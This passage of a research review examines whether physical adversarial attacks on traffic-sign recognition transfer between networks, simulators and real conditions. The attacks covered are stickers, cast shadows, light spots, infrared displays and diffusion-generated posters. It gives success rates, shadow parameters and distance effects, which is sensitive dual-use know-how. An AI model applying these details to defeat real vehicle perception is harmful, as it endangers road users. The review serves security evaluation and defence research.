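A single black rectangle fooled LISA-CNN on all three signs, with an average confidence of 80%. It measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size, so it hid much of the sign. A single white rectangle and a pair of white ones both failed on the yield sign. The other three pairs each contained at least one black rectangle and fooled the network on every sign.

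These results do not show that the stickers would work on a fourth sign, because Etim and Szefer chose the sticker positions using the same three images on which they report success. They also tested only one model, LISA-CNN, and one sign dataset, although they write that "the ideas should apply equally to other models". LISA-CNN is a poor basis for that expectation because it was the easiest network to fool in Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison.

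The wrong labels also suggest a simpler explanation than a shared weakness in how networks recognise signs. In 15 of the 16 successful cases, the label was "pedestrian crossing", one of the most common signs in LISA (1,085 of the 7,505 images that Yang and colleagues used). The network may default to a common label when a large block hides the symbol. If so, the same sticker could cause a different error, or none, on a network trained on other data. Etim and Szefer don't explain the pattern, and testing the stickers on a GTSRB network would have been a simple way to investigate it.

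### Which pairs remain untested

Few combinations of datasets have any transfer result at all.

| Perturbation crafted with | Tested on | What changed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs from LISA | German signs from GTSRB | Images, apparently with the same network | Yang and colleagues |
| LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN | The other of the two | Network and training data, but probably not the stop signs | *SLAP* |
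| Sign classifiers or general-purpose detectors | The other type of model | Network, task and training data | *SLAP* |
| Pedestrian photographs from INRIA | COCO and PASCAL VOC | Images and types of object | Zhu and colleagues |

No one seems to have run Yang and colleagues' test in the opposite direction, with perturbations learned on German signs and applied to US ones. Nor does anyone appear to have tested a perturbation from a LISA network on a network trained on GTSRB's original German stop signs. *The Outline of Deception* reports transfer between networks on the Chinese dataset TSRD, and Jia and colleagues report it between detectors trained on TT100K, which is also Chinese, but neither study tested its perturbations on a model trained on LISA or GTSRB.

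Pavlitska and colleagues' drive-through footage could help test whether attacks transfer between LISA and GTSRB. Running the footage made for the LISA-trained version of a network through the GTSRB-trained version would change the training data but keep the architecture, print and camera the same. Any wrong label would have to count as an error, because the GTSRB version cannot output "45 mph". The researchers could compare these errors with the same network's errors on their video of an unaltered stop sign.

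## Transfer between shadow and light generators

A shadow generator approximates the combined effect of the sun, the object that blocks it, the sign's surface and the camera. The attacker can only find shadows that the generator can produce, and may select one that works because of an unrealistic detail, such as a perfectly sharp edge. The attack has then overfitted to the generator, much as a perturbation can overfit to a surrogate network. Expectation over transformation only partly solves this problem, because the same generator produces all the random variations.

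### The cross-generator test

Research on attacks with 3D objects already has terms for this problem. *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021) distinguishes the surrogate renderer, which the attacker fully controls, from the target renderer, where the finished object has to work. For shadows, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two generators, $\theta$ the shape and position of the shadow, and $k$ its darkness. For a sign image $x$, the attacker uses $g_1$ to find

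$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta f_y\big(g_1(x,\theta,k)\big)$$

where $f_y$ is one fixed model's confidence in the true class. A full test would measure that model's error rate on the shadows drawn by $g_1$, then redraw the same shapes at the same darkness with $g_2$ and measure it again. Finally, the researchers would cast real shadows of those shapes on the signs and photograph them. The model never changes, so a fall in the error rate between $g_1$ and $g_2$ must come from the way the shadow is drawn.

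The test also needs random shadows as a control, because one generator may simply make signs harder to read than the other. In a hypothetical example, optimised shadows cause errors on 90% of images under $g_1$ and random shadows on 30%, while under $g_2$ the figures are 60% and 40%. Two-thirds of the errors from optimised shadows seem to transfer, but the increase in errors due to optimisation falls from 60 percentage points to 20.

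### Triangles of uniform darkness

Zhong and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation to place the corners of a triangular shadow, and darken only the part that falls on the sign. The search starts with a group of candidate triangles and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best position so far and the group's best position so far. If the search fails, it can restart up to four times.

They usually used triangles but also tested shapes with more corners. The table gives the success rates on the two networks that guided the search.

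| Corners | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.95% | 90.80% |
| 5 | 98.91% | 93.72% |
| 7 | 99.45% | 96.83% |
| 9 | 99.59% | 97.59% |

When the shadow had nine corners instead of three, the share of German signs on which the attack failed fell from 9.2% to 2.4%. The network was the same, so the success rate depends partly on which shapes the generator can draw. Zhong and colleagues still used triangles because complicated shadows look unnatural and are harder to cast.

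Darker shadows, which have a lower $k$, were more effective. On GTSRB-CNN, the success rate fell from 97.37% at $k=0.20$ to 66.73% at $k=0.70$. But Zhong and colleagues ran a new search for each value, so these results don't measure how well a shadow optimised for one darkness works when the real shadow is lighter. For real signs, they tried to avoid this mismatch by first casting a random shadow on the sign to measure $k$.

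Outdoors, the researchers used cardboard to cast a shadow on a US 25 mph speed-limit sign and moved a camera towards it. The classifier misread all 220 frames and labelled 95.91% of them as a 35 mph limit. Indoors, they used a flashlight in a dark stairwell to cast shadows on four speed-limit signs. The classifier misread 95% of the frames for one sign and 100% for the other three.

These results show that shadows designed in a simple simulator can work on real signs. However, the outdoor test covered only one sign, and Zhong and colleagues report no error rates for the real signs with a random shadow or no shadow. They also give no simulated rate for those signs, so the drop in attack success from simulation to reality is unknown. The network was presumably LISA-CNN, which is unusually easy to fool.

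A separate simulation suggests that the shadow has to be in the right place. Zhong and colleagues modelled how the shadow of a fixed piece of cardboard, one metre in front of a sign, would move with the sun. Across eight signs, the attack lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. For one German 30 km/h sign, it lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds, and around the equinox the shadow would slide sideways by roughly 5 centimetres in that time. A small error in a generator's geometry could therefore matter.

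### One pixel under two darkening rules

Zhong and colleagues darken pixels in the LAB colour format, in which L is lightness, A runs from green to red and B from blue to yellow. To check how real shadows behave, they compared shaded and unshaded areas in 400 photographs. On average, L in the shaded areas was 0.43 times its unshaded value, A was 0.99 times and B was 0.90 times. They took this to confirm that shadows mainly affect lightness, and their generator leaves A and B unchanged.

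The change in B may be larger than it looks. L normally runs from 0 to 100, but Zhong and colleagues discarded images with an average L below 120, so they probably used the common 8-bit format. This format scales L to a maximum of 255 and adds 128 to A and B. Neutral grey then has a B value of 128, and multiplying it by 0.90 gives about 115, a visible shift towards blue. Outdoor shadows are often bluish, because light from the sky still reaches them.

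The table gives rounded values for a light-grey pixel, such as one from the white lettering on a stop sign, under the two rules.

| Rule | L, A, B | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 204, 128, 128 | 198, 198, 198 |
| Multiply L by 0.43 | 88, 128, 128 | 81, 81, 81 |
| Multiply L, A and B by the measured ratios | 88, 127, 115 | 67, 83, 102 |

Both rules set the shadow's darkness to 0.43, but the network receives a dark grey pixel under one and a dark blue pixel under the other. The measured ratios are averages over many surfaces, so the shift on a particular sign might be larger or smaller.

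Changing only L also leaves red areas too vivid in the simulated shadow. Darkening a red pixel with RGB values of 200, 30 and 40 this way produces a colour outside the RGB range, which the software clips to about 123, 0, 0. Dimming the light on that pixel evenly to the intended lightness would give about 95, 9, 14.

Whether such differences change the label depends partly on how far the attack has pushed the network towards a wrong answer. In the digital tests, the search stops as soon as the label changes, so many successful shadows may have only just worked, and a small change in colour could restore the correct label. For physical attacks, Zhong and colleagues continue the search to strengthen the wrong label, which should then persist under larger differences.

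### One shadow for a whole approach

In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) looked for a single shadow that would keep working as a car approached a sign. They used 1,306 GTSRB sequences, each with 30 frames of the same sign. They cropped every frame to the sign and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels, then trained GTSRB-CNN on 85% of the sequences and attacked the rest.

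Their generator draws shadows with three or four corners and an opacity $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.7. It multiplies the lightness inside the shadow by $1-\alpha$, so an opacity of 0.57 darkens the sign as much as Zhong and colleagues' $k=0.43$. Both generators therefore use the same darkening rule and omit the same colour changes.

The generators differ in the steps that follow. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' generator blurs the shadow's edges, adds motion blur and rescales the brightness of the whole image, which also changes pixels outside the shadow. Edge blur alone can make a large difference. If the grey pixel in the table lay exactly on a straight shadow edge, a sharp edge would give it a lightness of either 88 (shaded) or 204 (unshaded), while blurring would give it about 146.

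The search also sets the shadow's opacity, whereas Zhong and colleagues measured the darkness on the sign beforehand. Outdoors, light from the sky and nearby surfaces limits how dark a shadow can be, so a shadow from the search may have the right shape but an opacity that an attacker cannot reproduce.

The generator also makes the shadow grow during the sequence, for example from 60% to 100% of its full size, to imitate the car's approach. But cropping and resizing have already made the sign about the same size in every frame. A stationary object's shadow would cover the same part of the sign during the few seconds of an approach, whereas the simulated shadow nearly triples in area. The published results do not cover a shadow of constant size, which might work better or worse.

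MohajerAnsari and colleagues generate shadows with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random shadows, keeps the better half, and combines and slightly alters those to create new ones. It scores each shadow partly by the classifier's response and partly by how much the shadow changes an attention map from DINO, a separate vision transformer that they fine-tuned on the same training signs.

An attack succeeds if one shadow makes the classifier misread at least a threshold number of the 30 frames. The table gives the share of sequences in which the attack met each threshold, with and without the attention term.

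| Frames misread | Triangle, without | Triangle, with | Four corners, without | Four corners, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 17 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| At least 27 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| At least 29 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

The headline range of 52.3% to 87.5% therefore combines different shapes and definitions of success. At the lowest threshold, an attack can count as a success even if the classifier labels 13 frames correctly. These rates are not directly comparable with Zhong and colleagues' 90.47% on GTSRB, because their search could use a new triangle for every image.

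The attention term raised success by 11 to 18 percentage points, but the printed formula makes the reason uncertain. The algorithm keeps the shadows with the lowest total loss, and the classification part of that loss is one minus the confidence in the true class. Minimising it favours shadows that leave the classifier confident in the correct answer. This may be a misprint. If the code uses the same formula, the search without attention was selecting for ineffective shadows, and the comparison greatly overstates the value of the attention term.

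MohajerAnsari and colleagues attacked only GTSRB-CNN, which classified 97.3% of clean test images correctly. They did not test the shadows on a second classifier, redraw them with another generator or cast them on real signs.

### Simulating added light

Adding light to a sign is harder to simulate with a lightness rule than casting a shadow. *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that Zhong and colleagues' method could not reproduce the changes in saturation that light causes on red areas, or reflections on black ones. The method multiplies lightness, so a black area, whose lightness is near zero, stays nearly black, but a real black surface can reflect a lamp or the sun. The criticism concerns the method's use for light rather than shadow, although the red-pixel example suggests that shadows have a similar colour problem.

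They replaced the fixed rule with a neural network. It receives a clean image $x$ and a mask $M$ marking the lit area, and predicts the change in each pixel:

$$x_{\text{sim}}=x+G(x,M)$$

The network learns from pairs of unlit and lit images by minimising the squared difference between its output and the lit image. It can therefore learn the different effects the same lamp has on red paint, black paint and various surface textures.

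For the digital tests, however, Hsiao and colleagues trained the network on synthetic light spots rather than photographs of real ones. They chose four images for each type of sign, adjusted the colours by hand until the light looked natural, and created 100 spots on each image. The network thus learned to imitate their adjustments. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) describes this as a general weakness of learned simulators, which tend to reproduce the rendering style of their training data.

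Hsiao and colleagues used a search that makes small changes to the centre of a circular spot, and to its radius if needed, then moves in the direction that increases the classifier's error. With 120 queries per search, they attacked four networks, including LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and succeeded on 60.9% to 82.2% of daytime images and 87.3% to 98.8% of night-time images. Each search queried the network it was attacking, so these rates don't measure transfer.

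A cross-generator test should redraw finished shadows with the second generator instead of running a new search, which would mix differences in the drawings with differences in how easy the generators are to search. In a comparison of light shapes with 120 queries on LISA, circles succeeded on 63.2% of images and ellipses on only 50.5%. Every circle is an ellipse, so the ellipse generator could have drawn every successful circle, but its search failed on some images where a circle worked.

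Hsiao and colleagues used real light in their physical tests. They recorded a 20-second video of light moving over each target sign and identified the lit areas by comparing the video with footage of the unlit sign. They fine-tuned the simulator on this footage, searched for a spot of light that would cause a misclassification, and recreated it with a round mirror by day or a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four campus signs under both kinds of light. For one warning sign, its confidence in the wrong label rose from 62% by day to 99% at night.

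This is good evidence that a simulator fitted to a particular sign and light source can guide a real attack. But Hsiao and colleagues show individual photographs rather than error rates over many frames, and they report no control with randomly placed spots. They also call adapting the simulator to the sign and light source "imperative", so their success does not show that a spot designed in a simulator without this adaptation would work.

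### Defences can overfit too

A defence trained on simulated shadows may work only against shadows from the same generator. Zhong and colleagues retrained LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN on images with random shadows from their generator, then attacked them with optimised shadows from the same generator. The share of attacks that failed rose from 1.73% to 40.93% on LISA-CNN and from 9.53% to 25.57% on GTSRB-CNN.

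Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) got much better results in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* by giving the network an extra image channel containing the sign's edges. They also trained it on shadowed images. On GTSRB, 78.02% of attacks failed at $k=0.43$, and 75.41% failed with much darker shadows at $k=0.20$.

But Wang, Mayor and colleagues tested with Zhong and colleagues' shadow code, which produces straight, sharp-edged shadows. These can leave clear lines in the edge image, which the network could learn to ignore. A real shadow with a soft edge might leave a fainter line or none. This could make the sign easier to recognise, or it could remove the cue the network uses to discount the shadow. The 78% therefore measures resistance to one generator, and it would take tests with another generator or real shadows to show how much of that resistance remains.

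The same caution applies to light attacks. Training on Hsiao and colleagues' simulated light spots cut the attack's success rate on daytime images to between 12% and 21%, but the test spots came from the same simulator. The LAMDA defence avoids this problem because it is trained without attacked images, but MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested it with shadows that darken only the L channel.

### Which parts of the test exist

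No published study appears to include the full cross-generator test on traffic signs, and the three that introduced the main generators each cover only part of it.

| Study | Optimised in a simulator | Redrawn in another simulator | Recreated on real signs | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes | No | Five sign tests, one of them outdoors | No |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) | Yes | No | No | No |
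| Hsiao and colleagues | Yes | No | Four signs, by day and at night | No |

Several other studies use more kinds of perturbation or different photographs, but they don't fill the gap in the middle of the table. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares digital shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions on two sign datasets, GTSRB and PTSD. In its tests, networks with spatial transformers resisted best, especially against changes in light. The ranking may help someone choose a network, but comparing shadows with patches of light, which are different attacks, does not show whether the same shadow works when another program draws it.

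*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extended Zhong and colleagues' attack to Street View photographs. This tests the generator on more realistic images but draws the shadows in the same way. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* chose the position of its infrared display in simulation, then photographed the physical display. It did not test a second simulator either.

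Limited software sometimes makes such comparisons difficult. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) could not compare its attack with an earlier one on all of GTSRB, because the earlier projection model was available only for a stop sign. Shadow attacks are easier to compare because Zhong and colleagues and MohajerAnsari and colleagues have published their code and attacked the same architecture, GTSRB-CNN. Someone could run Zhong's finished triangles through MohajerAnsari's generator and test both versions on one trained network. Keeping the shadow the same size in every frame would make the comparison more realistic.

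### Evidence from 3D rendering

Researchers have already moved finished 3D-object attacks on image recognition between renderers. *MeshAdv* (2018) changed the shapes of objects in a simple renderer and then displayed them in Mitsuba, a slower and more realistic one. The altered shapes still misled classifiers when the camera position and lighting stayed the same. In another test, the lighting could not be matched exactly because light bounced between objects. Varying the lighting during optimisation helped the attack transfer, and the altered object still made a detector miss a chair.

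*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) reports that adversarial objects optimised with one renderer still worked in Meshlab and Blender without a significant drop in performance. Attacks therefore don't always depend on the simulator used to optimise them.

Flat patches have had less success. Phute et al. (2025) write in *UNDREAM* that a patch optimised outside a realistic simulator often looks very different once placed inside it and loses some of its effectiveness, because the optimisation did not account for the simulator's lighting and other physical effects. They address this by optimising the object inside a photorealistic scene from the start.

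A shadow on a sign is probably more like the patch than like the altered object. Changing an object's shape changes its outline, which different renderers will draw in much the same way. A shadow does not change the sign's outline and works only through brightness, colour and the position of the shadow's edge, which differ between generators.

Existing 3D tools could help test this, but *ALLUDE* (2026) notes that researchers have to adapt an attack by hand before evaluating it in another method's renderer, and that attacks on signs usually avoid 3D rendering. Its simulator lets users change the time of day and add rain or fog. A 3D sign in such a scene, shaded by a virtual piece of cardboard, could serve as the second generator. It would include soft shadow edges and light from the sky if the renderer models them.

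## Transfer under varied distance, angle and light

To fool an approaching car, an altered sign must work on a network unfamiliar to the attacker and under distances, angles and lighting that the attacker cannot control. Most studies test only one of these two requirements. Irshad and colleagues measured transfer between networks on digital images but tested their prints on a single classifier. Pavlitska and colleagues filmed printed signs but apparently ran each film only through the network they had attacked.

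Eykholt and colleagues' detector study suggests that the effects of changing the detector and moving outdoors are not independent. Measuring them separately and multiplying the results would have overstated the attack's success roughly twofold. Indoors, the poster worked at least as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv2, so multiplying predicts a success rate of about 73% for Faster R-CNN outdoors, but the measured rate was 40.2%. For the stickers, the same calculation predicts 44%, and the measured rate was 18.9%.

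### Six attacks shown to work physically

In their review, Wang and colleagues found six sticker and poster attacks that had made a detector miss a real sign or report a false one in physical tests.

| Attack | Year | Hiding | Appearing | Physical transfer shown | Tried on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEFD | 2017 | Yes | No | No | No |
| RP2 | 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SIB | 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
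| FTE | 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One unnamed model |
| SysAdv | 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| DM | 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | One Tesla model |

AEFD is the attack from *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. SysAdv was designed to account for the whole driving system. DM, which later work calls NDD, uses an image-generation model. Four of the six attacks had been shown to transfer, and two of those four had also been tried on a vehicle.

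A study can count as a "yes" for transfer even if its test conditions were quite limited. Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on one unseen detector at up to 9 metres, and Jia and colleagues filmed FTE's transfer tests from straight ahead. Five of the six studies used only stop signs in their physical tests. The review also excludes shadows and projected light, so it omits tests such as those in *SLAP*, which ran the same filmed frames through several models in dim and brighter light.

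### Hiding a stop sign at six distances

Wang and colleagues then ran their own broader test. They recreated and printed the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks and tested them outdoors at 0 to 30 metres on six unseen detectors, three one-stage and three two-stage. They also tested each attack on the surrogate from its original study: YOLOv2 for RP2, YOLOv3 for SIB and YOLOv5 for FTE. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign; figures for the unseen detectors are averages across all six.

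| Distance | RP2, surrogate | RP2, unseen | SIB, surrogate | SIB, unseen | FTE, surrogate | FTE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 36.4 | 84.6 | 20.7 | 88.9 | 29.2 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 32.0 | 56.6 | 26.5 | 57.1 | 36.4 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 29.6 | 82.0 | 37.2 | 13.6 | 29.3 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 46.0 | 99.2 | 42.6 | 3.1 | 34.0 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 61.3 | 100 | 54.9 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
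| 25–30 m | 100 | 50.0 | 100 | 51.2 | 74.5 | 40.1 |
| Mean | 56.8 | 42.6 | 87.1 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 35.7 |

Success on the surrogate predicted transfer poorly. SIB did much better than RP2 on its surrogate but slightly worse on the unseen detectors. FTE had the lowest transfer rate here, although its rate of 89.8% was the highest in the original studies. Jia and colleagues measured that 89.8% using a speed-limit sign and detectors all trained on the same Chinese dataset. The new test used a stop sign, so the sign and the training data may both have contributed to the drop.

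At some distances, the attacks worked better on the unseen detectors than on the surrogate. At 15 to 20 metres, FTE hid the sign from its surrogate in only 3.1% of frames but from the unseen detectors in 34.0%. Features that the surrogate shares with the other detectors cannot easily explain this result. Some of the unseen detectors may have trouble with partly covered signs, or with any small sign. The published rates come without a comparison to a clean sign or a plain sticker, so the share of misses due to the optimised pattern is unknown.

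The missing comparison matters most at long range, where a stop sign fills few pixels and a detector is more likely to miss it even without an attack. All three attacks hid the sign from the unseen detectors more often beyond 20 metres than within 10 metres.

### DiffSign's posters

Distance has the opposite effect on an appearing attack, because the detector must find the false sign before it can report it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, released in November 2025, presents one such attack, DiffSign. It produces a poster that looks like graffiti or an advertisement but is labeled as a traffic sign by a detector.

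DiffSign uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description. For a false stop sign, the description might keep the sign's general look but replace the word "STOP" with a painted ghost. The attack generates an image, crops out the main object once the surrogate recognises it, applies random changes of view and pastes the object into a road scene. It then adjusts the starting noise and part of the text input to reduce

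$$L=L_s+\lambda L_d,\qquad L_d=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max(0,\;\tau-c_{y_t})^2$$

Here $C$ is the set of predicted boxes that best overlap the object, $c_{y_t}$ is a box's score for the attacker's chosen sign, and $\tau$ is the score at which the detector reports a sign. $L_s$ uses the image-and-text model CLIP to measure how poorly the picture matches the altered part of the description, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Without $L_s$, the word "STOP" often reappeared in the pictures.

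DiffSign approximates how the starting noise affects the finished picture by assuming that the picture changes in proportion to the noise. Computing the effect exactly would mean working back through every step of the generator. The approximation helps keep the time to make one attack to 27 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Once every selected box reaches the threshold, $L_d$ is zero, and the attack gains nothing from fitting the surrogate more closely. This may limit overfitting, but DiffSign does not test that explanation and describes the reasons for the attack's transfer as poorly understood.

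### Light and angle on the surrogate

The team printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from 0 to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. The surrogate, YOLOv5, reported the false sign in the following shares of frames.

| Light | Stop sign | 5 km/h speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloud, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
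| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall success rate of 83.3% combines three stop-sign rates that average 69% with speed-limit rates that average 98%. The team suggests that poor visibility explains the stop sign's weaker result at night, but darkness cannot be the whole explanation because it barely affected the speed-limit sign. The two tests also used different versions of YOLOv5, one trained on everyday photographs from COCO and the other on Chinese road scenes from TT100K, so either the design or the training could explain the difference.

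### Transfer in sunshine, from straight ahead

The team reports an average transfer rate of about 90% for the stop sign, measured on a sunny day with the camera facing the poster at 0 degrees, from 0 to 30 metres away. The figure therefore doesn't cover transfer at night, when even the surrogate detected the false stop sign in fewer than half the frames. An appendix gives further speed-limit results by distance, angle and light.

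The team also ran 1,000 digital tests, inserting its attacks into COCO photographs at random sizes and rotations. Comparing the digital and physical results for stop signs shows how well the digital test predicts the physical one.

| Detector | Physical test | Digital test |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (surrogate) | 92% | 82.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 94% | 92.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 64% | 78.6% |
| YOLOv11 | 81% | 84.4% |
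| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98% | 100% |
| DETR | 99% | 42.0% |

The digital test predicted the physical results fairly well for most of the seven detectors, but it was off by 57 percentage points for DETR, a transformer-based detector. DETR appeared to be the most resistant of the seven in the digital test but was one of the easiest to fool in the physical test.

SIB's false stop sign also did much worse in the DiffSign team's digital test than it had outdoors. Zhao and colleagues reported that it fooled Mask R-CNN in 56.2% of outdoor frames, but the examples they supplied for the digital test fooled the detector in only 6.7% of cases. The digital signs were at most 150 pixels wide, and the two teams may have used different versions of Mask R-CNN. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

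Averages over distance can also mislead. YOLOv4 detected DiffSign's false stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres. The DiffSign paper suggests that YOLOv4 may be poor at detecting small objects. At long range, a detector with that weakness would look resistant to attacks that make a false sign appear and vulnerable to attacks that hide a real one, even if neither attack exploited anything specific to that detector.

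### Why the posters transfer

Jia and colleagues argued that imitating a sign should transfer worse than destroying its features, and their own appearing attack succeeded in only 28.6% of frames on average across four unseen detectors. DiffSign does far better, perhaps because it starts from a picture that already has many of a stop sign's features. In another test, the DiffSign team removed one feature at a time from the description. The attack's success rate was 82% without the text, 69% without the usual colour and 62% without the usual shape. People relied more on the text, and only 19% of their answers identified a stop sign when it was missing. Detectors may therefore still recognise a red octagon without the word as a stop sign when many people would not.

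Resemblance alone does not explain the result. With the detection term $L_d$ removed, the attack's success on the surrogate fell to 0.9% for the stop sign and 0.3% for the speed limit. This test is similar to a random-pattern control, which most studies of altered signs lack, but it was digital and covered only the surrogate. NDD provides a rough control on unseen detectors because it generates pictures from the same description without guidance from a detector. Its pictures without the word "STOP" fooled Mask R-CNN in 44.4% of digital tests and Faster R-CNN in 36.5%. DiffSign scored about 100% on both, so optimisation added a great deal, but a substantial part of that success was possible without it.

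The attack worked less well on signs that the image generator had not learned well. In the digital ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, the success rate was 82.2% for the stop sign but 14.6% for a Chinese speed-limit sign. The detector had been trained on Chinese signs, so the lower rate shows that the generator could not draw the sign well enough, not that the attack fails to transfer to another country's network.

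The remedy is to start from a picture instead of random noise. Software works backwards from the picture to the noise that would have produced it, and the attack continues from that noise. Success rose to 82.5% when the attack started from a real speed-limit sign and changed part of its description, and to 65.7% when it started from a picture in a style the attacker chose. Both figures come from digital tests on the surrogate, so they do not show whether the remedy also improves transfer.

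### One infrared display, twelve networks

*The Spectrum Strikes Back*, from the Technical University of Munich, comes closer to testing networks and conditions together. Its persistence-of-vision display uses a rotating arm of near-infrared lights, which a camera with a long enough exposure records as a solid shape. The researchers used two simple shapes, a full circle and a pair of sectors, rather than optimising a detailed pattern. They simulated many positions on the sign to find where the shapes caused the most errors in two GTSRB-trained classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small.

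They then filmed a real stop sign indoors from four distances and ran the images through those two networks and ten others. As a control, they also placed the display at a position the simulation had not recommended, but they tested this only on the original two networks. In the table, an unseen network counts as fooled if at least one shape caused errors in more than half the frames. The other columns give error rates for the full circle.

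| Distance | Unseen networks fooled | ResNet-50, chosen position | ResNet-50, other position | ConvNeXt small, chosen position | ConvNeXt small, other position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1 of 10 | 100% | 1.5% | 40.7% | 0% |
| 10 m | 6 of 10 | 100% | 5.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 15 m | 8 of 10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 20 m | 9 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63.0% |

At 10 metres, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the display's position for the two networks used to choose that position. At 20 metres, ResNet-50 failed wherever the researchers put the display. The nine successes at 20 metres are therefore weak evidence that a chosen position transfers, because a bright circle elsewhere on the sign might have worked too. The six successes at 10 metres are more informative, though nobody tested other positions on the networks where they occurred.

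Almost all the networks read the sign correctly with the lights switched off, so the display's hardware cannot explain most of the errors. The exception in the stop-sign test was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. This network also made errors at 15 and 20 metres with the lights off.

ConvNeXt base was the most resistant classifier, misreading at most 22.5% of frames at any distance. It is a larger version of ConvNeXt small, one of the classifiers used to choose the position, and was trained on the same dataset. The same architecture trained on ImageNet misread every frame at 15 metres when the display showed a circle. In these tests, similar architecture predicted transfer poorly, and the training data seems to have mattered more.

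The researchers tested other lighting only on the original two networks. On ConvNeXt small, the pair of sectors caused errors in 97.0% of stop-sign frames at 15 metres in the indoor daytime test but in only 0.2% at night, when the camera recorded the shape inaccurately. The attack does not work in bright daylight because the camera's exposure is too short to capture the full shape. It also failed completely on a camera with a filter that blocks infrared light, so changing the camera can matter more than changing the network.

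Researchers also cannot safely infer error rates at distances they did not test. In a separate test with visible light, red circles caused errors in 42% to 99% of frames at 10 metres, depending on brightness. The rate was at most 1% at 15 metres and 100% at 20 metres.

The team also drove a car towards a 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park, starting 30 metres away and staying below about 10 km/h. They made five runs with a smaller display and tested seven networks on the footage.

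| Network | Mean error rate | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 28–64% |
| ConvNeXt small | 82% | 79–86% |
| ConvNeXt base | 39% | 23–60% |
| ResNet-152 | 82% | 72–93% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 84% | 74–98% |
| VGG-16 | 67% | 59–75% |
| ViT-32 | 84% | 73–95% |

These are the most direct results for unseen classifiers and a moving camera. The error rate for ConvNeXt base varied between 23% and 60% with the same sign, display and driving route, so a study with a single run could have reported either figure. The test had no run with the display in a different position, so we again can't tell how much the choice of position contributed.

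### Edge patches at close range

*The Outline of Deception* tested printed edge patches on its surrogate network, GTSRB-CNN, and on three unseen networks. The team photographed the patches in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the sign and from 15 degrees to either side. On the surrogate, success was similar at all three angles but fell with distance. Success varied with distance and angle in much the same way on the unseen networks, which suggests that the conditions and the choice of network had fairly separate effects over this range.

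However, the range is small. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so a sign that fills it looks about as large from 1.5 metres as a 60-centimetre sign does from 4.3 metres. Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor results, where the effects were not separate, came from a moving camera and signs up to 9 metres away. The team attributes the loss at greater distances to the small size of the prints, an explanation that a full-size print could test.

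### Documented and inferred reasons for the gap

One documented obstacle is unreleased code, which makes it hard to compare attacks. Wang and colleagues found no published code for RP2, SIB or FTE, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original teams. Their version of SIB succeeded on its surrogate 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original study. The DiffSign team could not fairly test FTE's success because the FTE paper lacked details such as the range of simulated views. A team can still test its own prints on more networks without other teams' code.

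Commercial systems are also closed. Wang and colleagues write that nobody has an effective general way to reverse-engineer them, which helps explain why few studies report results for cars.

Fieldwork takes time and money, as Wang and colleagues also report. They repeated each vehicle test three times and lacked the resources for the 30 or more repeats that might have allowed a statistical test for each combination. Most university groups cannot buy or borrow many cars.

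Other explanations are inferences. There appears to be no shared set of photographs of printed attacks for testing new networks, comparable to GTSRB for clean signs. DiffSign says its code and all its generated attacks will be released. Others could then print the same designs, but they would still have to take their own photographs.

Reviewing norms may also contribute, though this is a guess, since no source shows that reviewers discourage fuller tests. A paper can present a physical test on the surrogate and a digital transfer test as two separate successes, and comparison tables encourage this by recording transfer only as yes or no. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* marks RP2 as not transferable, while Wang and colleagues mark it as transferable, probably because the name refers to both the original classifier study and the later detector study.

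### The cost of testing more networks

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap cost can explain. Suppose a team wants to compare four attacks, each crafted on eight surrogates for five signs:

$$4\times 8\times 5=160\text{ prints}$$

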